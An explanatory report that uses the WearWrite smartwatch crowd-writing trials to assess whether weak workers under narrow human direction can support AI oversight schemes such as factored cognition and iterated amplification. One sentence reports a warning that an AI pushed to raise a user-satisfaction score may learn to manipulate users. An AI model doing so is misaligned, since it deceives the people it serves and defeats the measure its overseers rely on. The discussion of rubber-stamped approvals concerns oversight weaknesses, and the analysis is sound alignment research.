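# WearWrite and factored cognition: can weak workers complete complex work under human direction?

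## What are microtasks, factored cognition and amplification?

WearWrite is a system in which a person wearing a smartwatch directs paid online workers, who write a document at desktop computers. Nebeling, Guo and colleagues introduced it in *WearWrite* (2015), a paper they drafted with the system itself. Five hired workers who were not experts in the field produced the draft within three days, and the researchers then edited it on an ordinary computer. A second *WearWrite* paper, by Nebeling, To and colleagues (2016), presents a version in which the wearer dictates tasks, answers the workers' questions and is notified of major edits.

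Some proposals for keeping advanced AI under human control use a similar arrangement, with AI systems in place of the hired writers. The work would reach a person in pieces small enough to handle, so they could direct a great deal of work that they could neither do nor check alone. Whether WearWrite supports such proposals depends partly on who could see what. The workers shared the whole document in Google Docs, an online word processor, although a common description wrongly has each of them looking at a small fragment. The expert on the watch (from here on, the watch user) had the restricted view.

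### Crowd work and microtasks

Crowd work is paid work that a customer posts online for a large pool of strangers to pick up. Its best-known marketplace was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in late 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Customers paid by the task for jobs such as answering surveys, collecting data, moderating content and labelling examples for AI training. Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that it once had more than 500,000 registered workers and that the work was typically underpaid.

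Much of this work came as microtasks, which are pieces of work small enough to finish in minutes. *Microtask Detection*, a paper on finding microtasks in people's to-do lists, limits them to tasks that fit into gaps in the day of about five minutes or less. Task decomposition means splitting a large task into smaller ones and then combining the results, and it can change who is able to do the work. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues give the example of ranking a large set of photographs, which is hard to do in one sitting, though anyone with a spare moment can say which of two is better.

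A hundred photographs make 4,950 possible pairs, but a standard sorting procedure needs fewer than 600 comparisons to rank them, provided the judgments are consistent. No worker has to keep track of the ranking or even know that there is one, because the rules that pick the next pair and assemble the results (the structure of the work) produce it. Documents are harder to divide into separate tasks because a paragraph usually depends on the ones around it, while a worker can judge one pair of photographs without knowing how someone worded the verdict on another.

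### Factored cognition

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied how far thinking can be split up in this way. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the aim as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from people or programs "who don't know the big picture". The contributions should be mostly self-contained. A subtask is self-contained if someone can solve it without knowing the larger problem. For example, someone solving a self-contained part of a physics problem need not know that the larger problem involves physics. The candidate subtasks in Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* include reading three sentences and saying whether the first two imply the third, and finding one way in which the first step of a plan could go wrong.

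Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5019. The person given the problem starts by asking for 300 × 5019. A second person, who sees only that question, replies 1,505,700. Another person is asked for 50 × 5019 and replies 250,950. The first person then asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5019, and returns the answer, 1,761,669. The person who worked out 50 × 5019 didn't know, or need to know, that the original problem involved 351.

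In ordinary crowd work, the customer usually decides in advance how to divide the task. Under factored cognition, each worker also has to work out how to divide the piece they are given. This is easy for multiplication but much harder for another of Ought's examples, how to invest $100,000 to do the most social good.

To study task splitting on its own, Ought assumes away several difficulties of real workforces. All the workers want to help and have the same background knowledge, and each is available for about 15 minutes and never returns. This leaves a problem of algorithm design. Let *H* be such a worker, who takes a written task and returns a written answer. Ought asks whether a procedure *f*(*x*, *n*) can take any task *x*, call on *H* at most *n* times, and reach any desired answer quality if *n* is large enough. Ought thinks it reasonable to expect that no such procedure exists. If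 one did, a long enough series of newcomers working 15 minutes each could do anything that people now do after years of learning. Ought still pursues the goal because it may lead to methods that improve answers considerably before reaching a limit.

### Fifteen minutes and a hundred assistants

Ought illustrates the idea with a thought experiment. A person has a computer and 15 minutes to answer a question. They can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but they can't learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Ought calls it a one-step amplification when the person can also delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. The copies are just as capable and motivated, and each has 15 minutes by its own clock, but they run so fast that the person gets their answers at once.

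The hundred assistants supply 100 × 15 = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, of help. If each of them can call on 100 more assistants, the second level adds 10,000 × 15 = 150,000 minutes, or 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. A third level would add 250,000 hours.

These figures measure labour, not progress. Each person in the tree has at most 15 minutes, and spends part of it reading the question, thinking of a way to split it and making sense of the answers. A person who used all 100 assistants would have nine seconds per assistant to write a question and read the answer. The arithmetic doesn't show whether 2,500 hours divided this way can replace one person who studies a subject for a year.

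Errors also accumulate. If each assistant is right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, and the final answer needs all 100 to be right, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. Ought raises a related worry, that every worker may act sensibly on the piece they see while the overall result is wrong and nobody is in a position to notice. Workers could be allowed to ask questions about the tree of questions itself, but they would again have to examine it in fragments, and Ought concedes that this will probably be hard for the same reasons as solving the original problem in fragments.

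### Amplification and distillation

No one can hire 10,000 assistants for every question, and this is where machine learning comes in. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method in which copies of an AI model take the assistants' place. It alternates between two operations. Amplification makes an overseer (here a human expert) more capable by letting them delegate subquestions to many assistants and combine the answers. Distillation trains a single fast model to give the answers that the slower group gave. One round runs as follows:

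1. The overseer receives a question and thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers the subquestion. The overseer reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. The overseer combines what has come back into an answer to the original question.
4. The researchers train the model on many such pairs of question and final answer, so that it learns to produce the final answer directly.
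5. The improved model takes over as the assistant, and the next round begins.

At the start the model answers at random, so the overseer can answer only questions that a person could answer unaided. The model learns to copy these answers. Once it can answer simple questions, the overseer uses its answers to tackle slightly harder ones, and the model learns to copy those too. At every stage the overseer and model together should do a little better than the model alone, which gives the model something to learn from. Distillation also reduces the work needed for each question. Without it, the tree in Ought's thought experiment grows a hundredfold with each level; with it, each question takes one overseer and a handful of calls to the model. Christiano and colleagues reduce the overseer's work further by training a second model to imitate how the overseer splits questions and combines answers.

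The overseer does not have to read all the material either. To answer a question about the risks in a hundred-page design document, they could look at small parts as needed and keep splitting the question until each piece depends on a few isolated facts.

The 2018 experiments tested the loop on five small computational problems. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a fixed rule has rearranged 64 items many times. To find where it lands after 12 rounds, one can ask where it lands after 6, and then where an item starting from there lands after 6 more. On all five problems, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question per problem, while the other model used tens of millions of correct answers.

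So the loop can work when good splits are available. But a hand-written program did the splitting, with no human in the experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say their results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They argue that people probably can, partly because ten copies of the model working together need only do somewhat better than one copy. Even a 10% gain would give a useful training signal. They also note that human organisations often do far better than individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a model would not have.

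### Why alignment researchers want this

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers who train a system need a way to tell good behaviour from bad. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a picture is labelled correctly. Neither method works for the design of a city's transit system, because it is too large for one person to take in and evidence about how well it works may take ten years to arrive. In such cases developers tend to use an easy measure that usually tracks what they want, such as how satisfied users say they are. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system under strong pressure to raise that number may learn to manipulate the users.

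Amplification would give people another way to judge work. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account of the same research, uses the example of defending a large computer network. Nobody can follow every detail of that job, but a person can split it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. At the lowest level, a person can say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The approach assumes that people can find the smaller parts of a task and do the smallest ones themselves. If so, they could supervise work that they can't judge as a whole.

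Another advantage of explicit reasoning steps is that people can supervise them as well as the final result, as Ought's *Factored Cognition* tutorial (2022) argues. Distillation loses some of this advantage because the trained model doesn't keep the tree of questions. Christiano and colleagues expect that the model may reach its answers in an entirely different way, with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. So even if people have approved each step of the group's reasoning, they haven't necessarily approved the reasoning of the model that replaces it.

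### Three meanings of "weak"

In this report, a weak worker is one who lacks the knowledge or ability to do the whole task alone. This definition covers at least three conditions, and we can infer little about the others from evidence about one.

WearWrite's workers could write decent prose and read the whole document, but they knew little about its subject, academic research on crowd work. The obvious remedy for this kind of weakness is to tell people what they don't know, which the watch user did through notes and replies.

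Ought's fifteen-minute worker has little context, meaning knowledge of the whole task beyond their own piece. They have a computer science degree and are doing their best, but they have never seen the larger problem and will leave before they could understand it. More expertise would not help much, since a leading expert would be in much the same position, but a clearer question or a good note from the previous person might help a lot.

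The untrained model in amplification has little general ability. It answers at random, and giving it facts or context would not improve its answers until it has learned something from training. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses "weak" in a related sense, for less capable language models that supervise the training of a more capable one.

An overseer can also be weak, meaning they could neither do the task alone nor judge the finished result directly. The watch user was instead limited by a narrow interface, which lets a person see and say only a little about the work they direct. As an expert, the watch user could have written the paper with a keyboard and some free days. Some AI proposals impose a similar limit on purpose, with a "low-bandwidth" overseer who may read only very short inputs.

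The claim under test is that workers who are weak in one or more of these senses can together complete complex work that none of them could do alone, when the person directing them sees or understands only part of the work.

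## How did WearWrite work, and what did its trials find?

WearWrite had two main trials. The first was the three-day drafting of the 2015 paper. In the second, published in 2016, seven people used a revised version for a week, each directing a changing group of workers who mostly stayed for a few minutes. In both trials, the workers turned rough notes into prose, and the person using the watch managed to direct them. The quality of the prose is much less clear, because the researchers reported how long the documents grew and how many edits users accepted, but had no baseline to compare the documents with.

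### From a dictated note to a finished sentence

The outline for the 2015 paper includes a note asking whether people could write while running or taking the bus. One of the researchers dictated it to a watch, and the speech recogniser heard "ride my" instead of "write". In the 2016 version of the system, which Nebeling and colleagues built around a queue of tasks, a note like this one would travel as follows:

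1. The watch user dictates the note, which appears as a bullet point in a shared Google Doc.
2. The user dictates a task to go with it, such as turning the note into a sentence for the introduction. The task joins the queue.
3. A worker at a desktop computer asks for something to do. WearWrite hands out the user's own tasks first. If none are waiting, it offers one of four generic tasks, so work can go on while the user is busy with something else.
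4. The worker opens the document and writes the sentence. WearWrite advises workers to spend about five minutes on a task.
5. If the note is unclear, the worker asks a question. It appears on the watch, and the user dictates a reply.
6. WearWrite measures the length of the worker's edit. It automatically accepts insertions under 60 characters, and replacements or deletions under 30. It sends anything larger to the watch with a thumbnail image, and the user decides whether to accept it.

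The length limits save the user a lot of tapping. Sixty characters is roughly ten words, so most new sentences reach the watch and most spelling corrections don't. But the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. A worker could reverse the meaning of a sentence by inserting "not", or change "four" to "five", and the user wouldn't be asked to approve either edit.

In the 2015 trial, the real note about running and buses seems to have become a remark that a smartwatch wearer could complete a professional task while jogging. The researchers cut the remark when they edited the paper.

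### Who could see what

WearWrite's workers had the full Google Doc open on a large screen. Nebeling and colleagues report that workers in the 2015 trial started by reading the entire outline to understand the research. Each worker received a specific task on a page with a notice that others might be working at the same time and an invitation to make any other improvements they noticed. Workers commented on each other's text. They also used the outline as a shared to-do list, crossing out finished points instead of deleting them so that everyone could see what was left.

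Other systems do restrict what writers see. *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh, 2016) describes MicroWriter, in which people can complete each task with limited awareness of what the others have done. Teevan also worked on WearWrite, which may be one reason people think its workers saw only fragments.

WearWrite's watch user saw much less than the workers did. In 2015 the watch showed the workers' comments and the text of each edit, with a screenshot of the page it came from. The user could also browse the whole document as thumbnails, though Nebeling and colleagues concede that this was "not easy" on such a small display. The 2016 version showed even less because it left out the smaller edits.

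The watch user knew the subject and had dictated the outline, so they could often tell from a fragment on the screen whether a worker had misunderstood the point. The workers could read the whole document but had to guess which sentences an expert would find wrong or irrelevant.

### Two rehearsals with freelance writers

Before the main 2015 trial, the researchers ran two smaller ones without a watch. They used ordinary computers but limited themselves to interactions a watch would allow. In each trial, they hired four or five writers by the hour on oDesk, a marketplace for freelancers, and asked them to write a paper together in Google Docs. In a short account of the system, Nebeling and colleagues report that three academic papers were written with this approach. If those are the papers from the two smaller trials and the paper about WearWrite itself, only one involved a watch.

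The first rehearsal produced a two-page paper about text shortening. The researchers had paid Mechanical Turk workers to cut down a short text and answer some survey questions, and they gave the oDesk writers a spreadsheet of the results and a few bullet points with the main findings. The writers had to explain the study, draw the charts and say why it mattered. They did well with individual passages but wrote little of the framing that explains a study's purpose. The quality of the writing and images also varied between writers. The writers wanted more structure, and the researchers found it overwhelming to approve or reject each change individually.

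In the second rehearsal the researchers provided more structure. They asked the writers to recreate a published paper and gave them a template, suggested points for each section and the original images. This time the writers often commented on each other's work, which left the researchers with less organising to do. But the notifications from Google Docs included too little of the surrounding text for the researchers to give feedback efficiently. One writer also found the original paper online and could have consulted it, which weakens the exercise as a test of whether people can write up research they don't understand.

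The two rehearsals led to the main lesson of the 2015 paper, that "the workers often needed more structure and the authors more context". Structure here mostly means knowing what to do next. The workers had plenty of material but needed someone to turn "write a paper" into jobs with a beginning and an end, a problem WearWrite's task queue was meant to solve. The researchers in charge knew the research thoroughly but couldn't tell from a notification how a changed sentence fit the text around it, so WearWrite's page screenshots were meant to give them that context.

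The screenshots did not make the workers more familiar with the field. Explaining it to them takes the expert time, and a watch user has little to spare. Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, compared several ways for a customer to brief crowd writers, based on the effort for the customer and the value to the worker. For early drafts, naming the biggest problem with the text took the customer little effort and was useful to workers. Later on, highlighting the passage that needed improvement helped workers more. A watch user can easily dictate the biggest problem, but highlighting a passage on a thumbnail is much harder, so a watch probably suits the start of a writing project better than the end.

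### A paper about its own writing

In the main 2015 trial, the task was to write the paper about WearWrite itself. The researchers dictated an outline of section headings and short notes, corrected the speech recogniser's mistakes by hand, and supplied the figures. Workers took tasks at random from a web page, which had one button to skip a task and another to get the next one.

Nebeling and colleagues intended to do everything on the watch, but this "proved unwieldy", so they hired the workers from a desktop computer and sometimes used one to get around bugs in the prototype. When a worker emailed them, they asked the worker to repost the message as a comment in the document so that they could reply from the watch. Two researchers took turns as the watch user and spent nearly all of their time on the watch.

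The freelancers' listed rates ran from $5.56 to $50 an hour, and the researchers ended up paying everyone at least $10. The draft took 36 hours and 20 minutes of paid work and cost $810, or about $22 an hour. The paper lists five workers in the main text but four in the summary of costs, and doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the researchers recruited five and only four contributed. Either way, the average worker spent about seven to nine hours on the project, long enough to learn quite a lot about it.

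Together the workers made 117 insertions, 170 replacements, 107 deletions and 48 formatting changes. The watch user wrote 68 comments to answer their questions and give further instructions, about one for every half hour of paid work, which is a modest amount of direction for a research paper. The researchers report that the watch user had a lot of idle time and that occasional suggestions and feedback on edits were enough.

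In an early draft, the workers argued that this idle time showed the text was already good enough, since the watch user had time to make corrections and didn't. The researchers kept the idle time in the final paper but rightly dropped the argument, because a person reading on a watch may also make no corrections when the mistakes are hard to see.

The random order of tasks caused some trouble. One worker was assigned the abstract before the rest of the paper existed, and missed many of the key points. The watch user noticed the half-written text and left a comment asking the worker to postpone the abstract. Experienced researchers sometimes write the abstract first, but they already know what the paper will contain, while a newcomer has to learn that from the paper. The researchers then made it clearer that workers could skip tasks. As workers got used to the project, they increasingly picked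 sections for themselves, which the researchers thought worked better. The researchers still wanted to keep some central control, because workers who choose freely may take the easy jobs and leave the hard ones undone.

### Where the workers' knowledge ran out

The researchers considered "Related Work", the section that explains how a paper differs from earlier research, the poorest part of the draft. The outline named a number of projects, with brief notes on several, but the draft begins with a medical study in which fifteen patients wore smartwatches designed to detect convulsive seizures. The watches detected all seven seizures that occurred. The draft then moves on to smart glasses for police officers and office badges that record conversations, before returning to medicine with a doctor who hands out watches to patients.

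This is understandable, because the seizure study, like WearWrite, is about smartwatches. A worker needs some idea of what researchers in this field argue about to see that the study has no bearing on how to direct writers from a watch. The workers did much better where the outline specified what to discuss. Their sentences on three earlier crowd-writing systems, all named in the outline, went into the final paper almost unchanged. But they left out research on better ways to enter text on a watch, which the outline also mentioned, and the researchers put it back in the final edit.

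A similar thing happened with the example in the introduction. The outline had a simple story in which a student asks a question about a paper and an author answers by voice while out running. The workers replaced it with one about a scientist on a sailing holiday who gets a request for clarification, decides a brief reply would be unprofessional, and uses her watch to direct a crowd to write a white paper. The researchers found this too complex and cut it.

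Some of the workers' own ideas were good, and they seem to have been thinking about the paper's content. They suggested clearer terms for concepts in the outline, some of which the researchers adopted. They pointed out that faulty speech recognition could make the watch user's comments confusing. They also asked for an explanation of why this paper was a representative test, as a reviewer might well have done.

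The workers themselves first drafted the statement that they "took ownership of the writing task" and showed a lot of creativity. After the first day, the watch user started adding observations about the experiment to the document, since the paper needed some results to report, and the workers wrote these up. The researchers read the statement and kept it, so they presumably agreed, but it is closer to a joint account by the participants than to an independent assessment.

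### The final edit

The researchers printed the crowd's draft next to their final version, so readers can see what they changed. They changed the passages about the writing process least. Large parts of the sections on communication, difficulties and creativity are nearly the same in both versions. The workers were experts on this subject, unlike most others, because they had taken part in the process. The researchers replaced most of "Related Work", rewrote the abstract and conclusion, and shortened the introduction. They also spent part of the final edit making the vocabulary consistent, because different workers had called the watch user by five different names.

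They also toned down several claims. The workers had written that the experiment "formally validated" the paper's central thesis, and that a watch user gets the same results as someone at a desktop computer. In the final version, the results are "comparable", which is still a strong claim given that nobody wrote the paper at a desktop for comparison.

The researchers describe the $810 draft as a good starting point for final revisions, which seems fair. They don't report how long those revisions took, so it's hard to tell how much time the crowd saved them. The workers did most of the job if the final edit took an afternoon, but the researchers might have been about as quick without them if it took three days. The trial does show that people from outside the field could get a research paper to the stage where experts were willing to edit it. The experts still had to judge the whole document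 on a full-sized screen before they published it.

The workers seem to have liked the arrangement. Three of the four accepted an offer to be named as authors and said they would be happy to continue for free. They had a stake in the document and several hours' experience of it, unlike workers who pick up a five-minute task from a stranger.

### Seven users for a week

The 2016 trial was much closer to ordinary microtask work. Over one week, 205 hires supported the seven watch users, or about 29 per user. The hires involved 142 distinct worker IDs, so 63 were repeat hires. The workers completed 584 tasks in 51.6 hours, for $190.85 in total.

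| | 2015 paper | 2016 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Watch users | Two researchers, taking turns | Seven |
| Workers | Four or five freelancers | 205 hires (142 distinct worker IDs) |
| Paid time | 36 hours 20 minutes | 51.6 hours |
| Average time per hire | Seven to nine hours | About 15 minutes |
| Total cost | $810 | $190.85 |
| Average pay per hour | About $22 | About $3.70 |
| Result | Draft of one research paper | Documents 1,758 words longer in total |

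Tasks took 5.3 minutes on average, close to the suggested five. The average worker did about three tasks and stayed for 15 minutes, the same time that Ought allows its hypothetical worker. But a WearWrite worker could spend that time reading the whole document, whereas Ought's worker sees only one small question.

The pay was low but probably not unusual for this kind of work. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, logged 3.8 million tasks and found that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. The difference in pay between the two WearWrite trials is one reason to be cautious about combining them. The 2015 workers were freelance writers who earned about six times as much per hour as the other trial's workers and stayed about thirty times as long. Even if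 a long project can succeed with them, it might not succeed with a stream of people who stay for 15 minutes.

Nebeling and colleagues mainly set out to test whether people could fit this kind of management into their day. They found that users captured ideas as they came to mind and directed the crowd in spare moments during their normal routines. Seven people doing this for a week is reasonable evidence that it is possible.

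Some workers deleted technical terms from the text. A general editor can easily mistake an unfamiliar word with an exact meaning in the field for clumsy writing. Most technical terms are shorter than 30 characters, so under the length rule WearWrite would accept such a deletion without asking the user. The expert, the only person involved who would recognise the mistake, would have to notice the gap later. Workers' edits also clashed. Workers with access to the whole document can see what others have written, but that doesn't settle whose version should be kept when two people want to change the same passage.

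### How much did the documents grow?

In the 2016 trial, the documents grew to an average of 258% of their starting length, an increase of 158%.

Even that overstates how much the crowd wrote, because the researchers calculated a ratio for each user and then averaged the seven ratios. Short documents can push such an average up. Suppose one user's document grows from 100 words to 400, and another's from 500 to 600. The ratios are 400% and 120%, which average 260%, but the two documents together grew from 600 words to 1,000, or 167% of their original length.

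By the same calculation, the combined text of all seven users roughly doubled, from 1,683 words to 3,441. The average user's text grew from about 240 words to about 490, with more than seven hours of paid work costing $27. These are short documents, closer in length to a long email than to a research paper.

The net increase understates the workers' effort, since they also rewrote and corrected existing text. Length is also a poor measure of success for this kind of work, because removing unnecessary words may improve a document more than adding the same number. The 2015 draft "grew to be too long", and the researchers improved it by making it much shorter.

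### What the 96% acceptance rate means

Workers in the 2016 trial made 940 edits, and experts accepted 96% of them. This appears to be the best evidence for the quality of the work, because the experts knew what they wanted to say.

WearWrite accepted small edits automatically under its length rule, so the experts didn't read all 940 changes on their watches. Major edits did go to the watch, but users accepted fewer than a third of them there. The remaining accepted edits must have been either short enough for automatic acceptance or approved away from the watch. The 96% figure therefore doesn't measure how well people judge writing on a tiny screen. If anything, the low share of major edits accepted on the watch suggests that users often preferred to leave those decisions for later, or never got round to them.

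Users may also accept an edit they don't think is good, because it seems harmless or not worth arguing about. Accepting a mediocre sentence and fixing it later at a desk can be quicker than explaining by voice what is wrong with it. Similar habits are a concern wherever people approve a long series of small actions, including those of AI agents.

Very high approval rates are normal in microtask work. In the records that Hara and colleagues collected from Mechanical Turk, where the typical worker earns $2 an hour, customers approved 99.4% of the tasks for which a verdict was available. That figure isn't directly comparable to WearWrite's 96% acceptance rate, because a Mechanical Turk customer decides whether to pay for a task, while a WearWrite user decides whether to keep a change in a document. Customers may also approve poor work because they don't want to deny someone a few cents. Still,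 when low-paid work is almost always approved, a 96% acceptance rate is weak evidence that an expert would be happy with the result.

### The missing comparisons

The researchers had no versions written another way to compare the documents with, so we can't tell whether the crowd improved them. The obvious comparison is with a person who has the same watch and the same week but no workers. Without it, we also can't tell how much of the growth came from the crowd and how much came from users who now had a reason to keep returning to their documents.

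There is some evidence for the second effect. *Characterizing the Mobile Microtask Writing Process*, a controlled study that also lasted a week, looked at people writing on their phones. Some of them broke the work into microtasks, mostly small edits and insertions that needed little typing, and completed these themselves on commutes or while waiting for meetings. Overall, they wrote and edited more than people who worked on the document directly. So dividing up the work can increase a writer's output even if they do all of it themselves.

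Comparing WearWrite with an expert at a keyboard would show what the watch user gives up. In *How We Write with Crowds*, Feldman and McInnis (2020) reviewed 24 systems for writing with crowds, including WearWrite. Some had matched the quality of a single writer, but designers had found this difficult because they had to divide the work among people who often contributed independently, then keep the result coherent. So we can't assume that WearWrite's documents were as good as what its users would have written alone.

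The most useful test of whether a person can direct weak workers through a narrow interface would be a third one, in which the same workers finish the document from the same outline with nobody supervising from the watch. The 68 comments in 2015 may have made the difference between a usable draft and a confused one, or the freelancers might have produced something similar from the outline alone. The misplaced abstract shows that the watch user could catch and correct a problem, but the seizure study shows that a large digression could stay in the draft despite three days of supervision. One example of each isn't enough to estimate how much the supervision helped.

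These comparisons would also need a fair way to judge the documents. Readers could rate them without knowing how each was written, and experts could count the factual errors. Neither trial did this. An error count would be especially useful because workers who write well but don't know the subject tend to make mistakes that read smoothly. The researchers could then have checked how many of these errors the watch user noticed.

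The 2015 workers saw the problem too. In a section of their draft called "Objective Assessment", they proposed asking colleagues who had no part in the project to review the paper as they would any other submission. They also suggested having an expert write a paper alone, to compare the expert's hours with the crowd's. They left the number of reviewers as "N", and the sentence meant to report the reviewers' verdict stops after "The result was". The researchers removed the section from the final version.

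## Which claims of amplification does WearWrite test?

Even if reviewers had praised the drafts highly, it would still be unclear what we can learn from WearWrite about overseeing AI, because its participants fit the roles in amplification in two ways. The crowd workers could be the overseers, since each had limited knowledge and did a small part of a larger job, much like the people in Ought's tree of questions. Or the watch user could be the overseer, with the workers standing in for AI systems that write more than a person can read.

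The choice affects how much a given fact weakens the comparison. For example, WearWrite's workers could read the whole document, which is a serious problem if they represent overseers who see only a fragment, but a much smaller one if they represent AI workers.

### Who is the overseer?

In Ought's tree, everyone except the people at the bottom delegates work to others and oversees them. If people with little knowledge could reliably answer hard questions this way, developers could use their answers to train an AI model. If we treat WearWrite's workers as the overseers, it tests whether a group of people with little knowledge can do work that none of them could do alone. The watch user's role is less clear. They resemble the person who asks the question at the top of the tree, except that they already know much of the answer.

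If the watch user is the overseer, WearWrite tests the claim that a few short messages are enough to direct and correct a large amount of work. This is the more natural comparison, since a person supervising many AI workers will also see only a little of what they do. But the gap in knowledge is reversed. The watch user knew far more about the subject than the workers did, whereas Christiano and colleagues want amplification to handle tasks that the overseer can split up but can't solve directly.

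| | WearWrite | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Who is weak? | The workers, who don't know the subject. The watch user knows it but has a narrow interface. | The model at first. Later the overseer, who could not do the harder tasks alone. |
| Who sees the whole? | The workers | Nobody has to. In the 2018 experiments, the model did. |
| Who splits the task? | Mostly the expert, in an outline written beforehand | The overseer, one subquestion at a time |
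| Who checks? | The expert, on the watch and later at a desktop | The overseer, who decides what to make of each answer |
| What counts as success? | A document like one the expert could write at a desktop | The overseer and several copies of the model do better than one copy |

The two arrangements also differ in who puts the pieces together. In amplification, the overseer combines the answers to the subquestions, at least until the model is good enough to help. In WearWrite, the watch user left this job to the crowd, which Nebeling and colleagues present as an advantage because experts don't have to fit their contributions into the document themselves.

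### What the 2018 experiments trained and measured

Let *X* be the model and *H* the overseer. Christiano and colleagues write *Amplify*<sup>*H*</sup>(*X*) for the team of *H* and several copies of *X*. *X* learns by imitating this team.

In one of their five problems, for example, a table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 strings of six binary digits. The model has to add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`, where a star can be either digit. Sixteen strings match this pattern. *H* fills in the first star both ways, asks the model for the sums of `00*1**` and `01*1**`, which cover eight strings each, and adds the two answers. Once the model can handle patterns with three stars, *H* can therefore use it to answer questions about four, and the model then learns to answer those directly. When no stars are left, *H* looks up the value in the table, which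 is always correct.

Besides the rearrangement problem, the model calculated the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables, found the distance between two points in a network, and identified which group a point belonged to. The questions were strings of symbols, with no ordinary language. Training began with small versions of each problem, which the researchers made harder whenever the model predicted at least 85% of the team's answers. They then measured its accuracy on questions it had not seen. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers.

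The model was always a little less accurate than the team it was copying. The team also lost some accuracy at each new level of difficulty, because it needed several correct answers from the model to produce one of its own. These losses stayed small enough for the method to work on all five problems.

The hand-written algorithm that stood in for *H* split each problem in a way known to be sound. If the sums for `00*1**` and `01*1**` are right, so is their total. An outline for a research paper does not give this guarantee, since every section can be competent while the whole paper makes a poor argument.

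WearWrite has almost the opposite strengths. A real person directed work on a messy task with no correct answer, but nobody trained a model on the results or measured whether dividing the work had improved them. The two studies don't clearly fill each other's gaps, because the 2018 training depended on exact splits and reliable lookups, and WearWrite gives no reason to think that a person directing real work could supply either.

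### The best case for the analogy

The watch user wrote very little of the 2015 draft. A dictated outline and 68 comments were enough for people outside the field to produce something the researchers thought worth editing. An overseer in amplification has a similar task. Christiano and colleagues explain that a human must take part because there is no outside measure of a good answer. The model has to learn what people want from how the human combines the answers to subquestions, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. No program could have scored the WearWrite paper either, so the workers had to infer what the researchers wanted from rough notes and short replies, and on many points they succeeded.

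Workers could also ask when a note was unclear. The basic loop in amplification doesn't include clarifying questions, although Ought mentions them as a possible addition. They seem to have been valuable in WearWrite, where the speech recogniser sometimes garbled the instructions. When an overseer can say only a little at a time, it helps if the worker can say which part is unclear.

WearWrite's task was harder than amplification's in one respect. Its workers edited the same document at the same time, which caused clashes, while copies of a model can take turns so that each starts from finished work. WearWrite should give some encouragement to anyone who doubts that short directions can improve complex work at all.

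### The case against

A sceptic would describe the same trial as ghostwriting directed from a smartwatch. Experts who knew what their paper should say dictated an outline and hired writers who could read the whole document. The experts divided the work only once, and they knew more than the writers they were correcting. They could have written the resulting paper themselves.

All of this is accurate, but how much it matters depends on who the overseer is.

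#### The expert's outline

The outline is a big problem if the workers are the overseers. Finding a good way to split a question is often the hardest part of answering it, and someone who understood the subject had mostly done that for them. Ought expects the people in its tree to find good splits with the tree's help. A person might first ask others, "What approach should we take to problem #1?", and then ask someone else to carry out the suggested approach. WearWrite's workers did suggest changes to the paper's structure, but they were adjusting an existing plan.

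If the watch user is the overseer, splitting the task is their job, and an outline is a legitimate way to do it. But the WearWrite outline also supplied much of the content, because it specified which earlier systems to discuss and what the paper was going to argue. By contrast, an overseer who asks for 50 × 5019 as a step in computing 351 × 5019 supplies none of the answer. An overseer in amplification may use what they know, but the method can't depend on their already knowing most of the answer, or it would fail on the questions people need it for.

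An outline containing only questions would be a better test. A question such as "Which earlier systems let one person direct a group of writers?" divides the work without naming the systems. Judging by the seizure study in "Related Work", the WearWrite crowd might have had trouble with such questions.

#### What the workers could see and learn

Unlike ordinary crowdsourcing, factored cognition leaves participants to split up the task themselves and gives each of them only a few minutes to learn about it and contribute before leaving. Someone who edits a Wikipedia page, by contrast, may have spent years becoming an expert on its topic.

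The 2015 WearWrite trial was crowdsourcing in both respects, because the expert did most of the splitting and the workers had hours to learn about the project. The 2016 workers came closer to factored cognition because they stayed so briefly, but they still worked from someone else's plan.

These differences matter because Ought wants to record every step of people's reasoning so that a machine can learn to imitate it. Each person therefore works in a separate workspace and sees only a question and the answers to any subquestions they ask. This isolation and a short time limit prevent anyone from building up unrecorded knowledge the way the writers in the 2015 trial did.

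Ought considers this kind of gradual learning particularly hard to replace. Someone halfway through a mathematics textbook has already solved many easier problems, and has picked up concepts and habits that a newcomer lacks. So if the workers are the overseers, we can't learn from WearWrite whether isolated contributions would be enough, because even a flawless paper might have depended on what its writers learned during those hours.

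Ought has also worked with less restrictive arrangements. Its *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes two apps for experiments with people. Mosaic organised the work as a tree of questions and answers. Relay dropped that requirement so that Ought could see how people would choose to divide a problem. Relay's participants solved programming puzzles and, like WearWrite's workers, left notes for each other in a shared Google Doc. But each participant had only ten minutes, and they had to find their own way of dividing the problem, so Relay is a much closer test of factored cognition than WearWrite.

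The objection is much weaker if the watch user is the overseer. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model received all the data for a problem, such as every connection in a network, while *H* could only look up individual facts. Likewise, WearWrite's workers had access to everything, while the overseer saw only parts of it.

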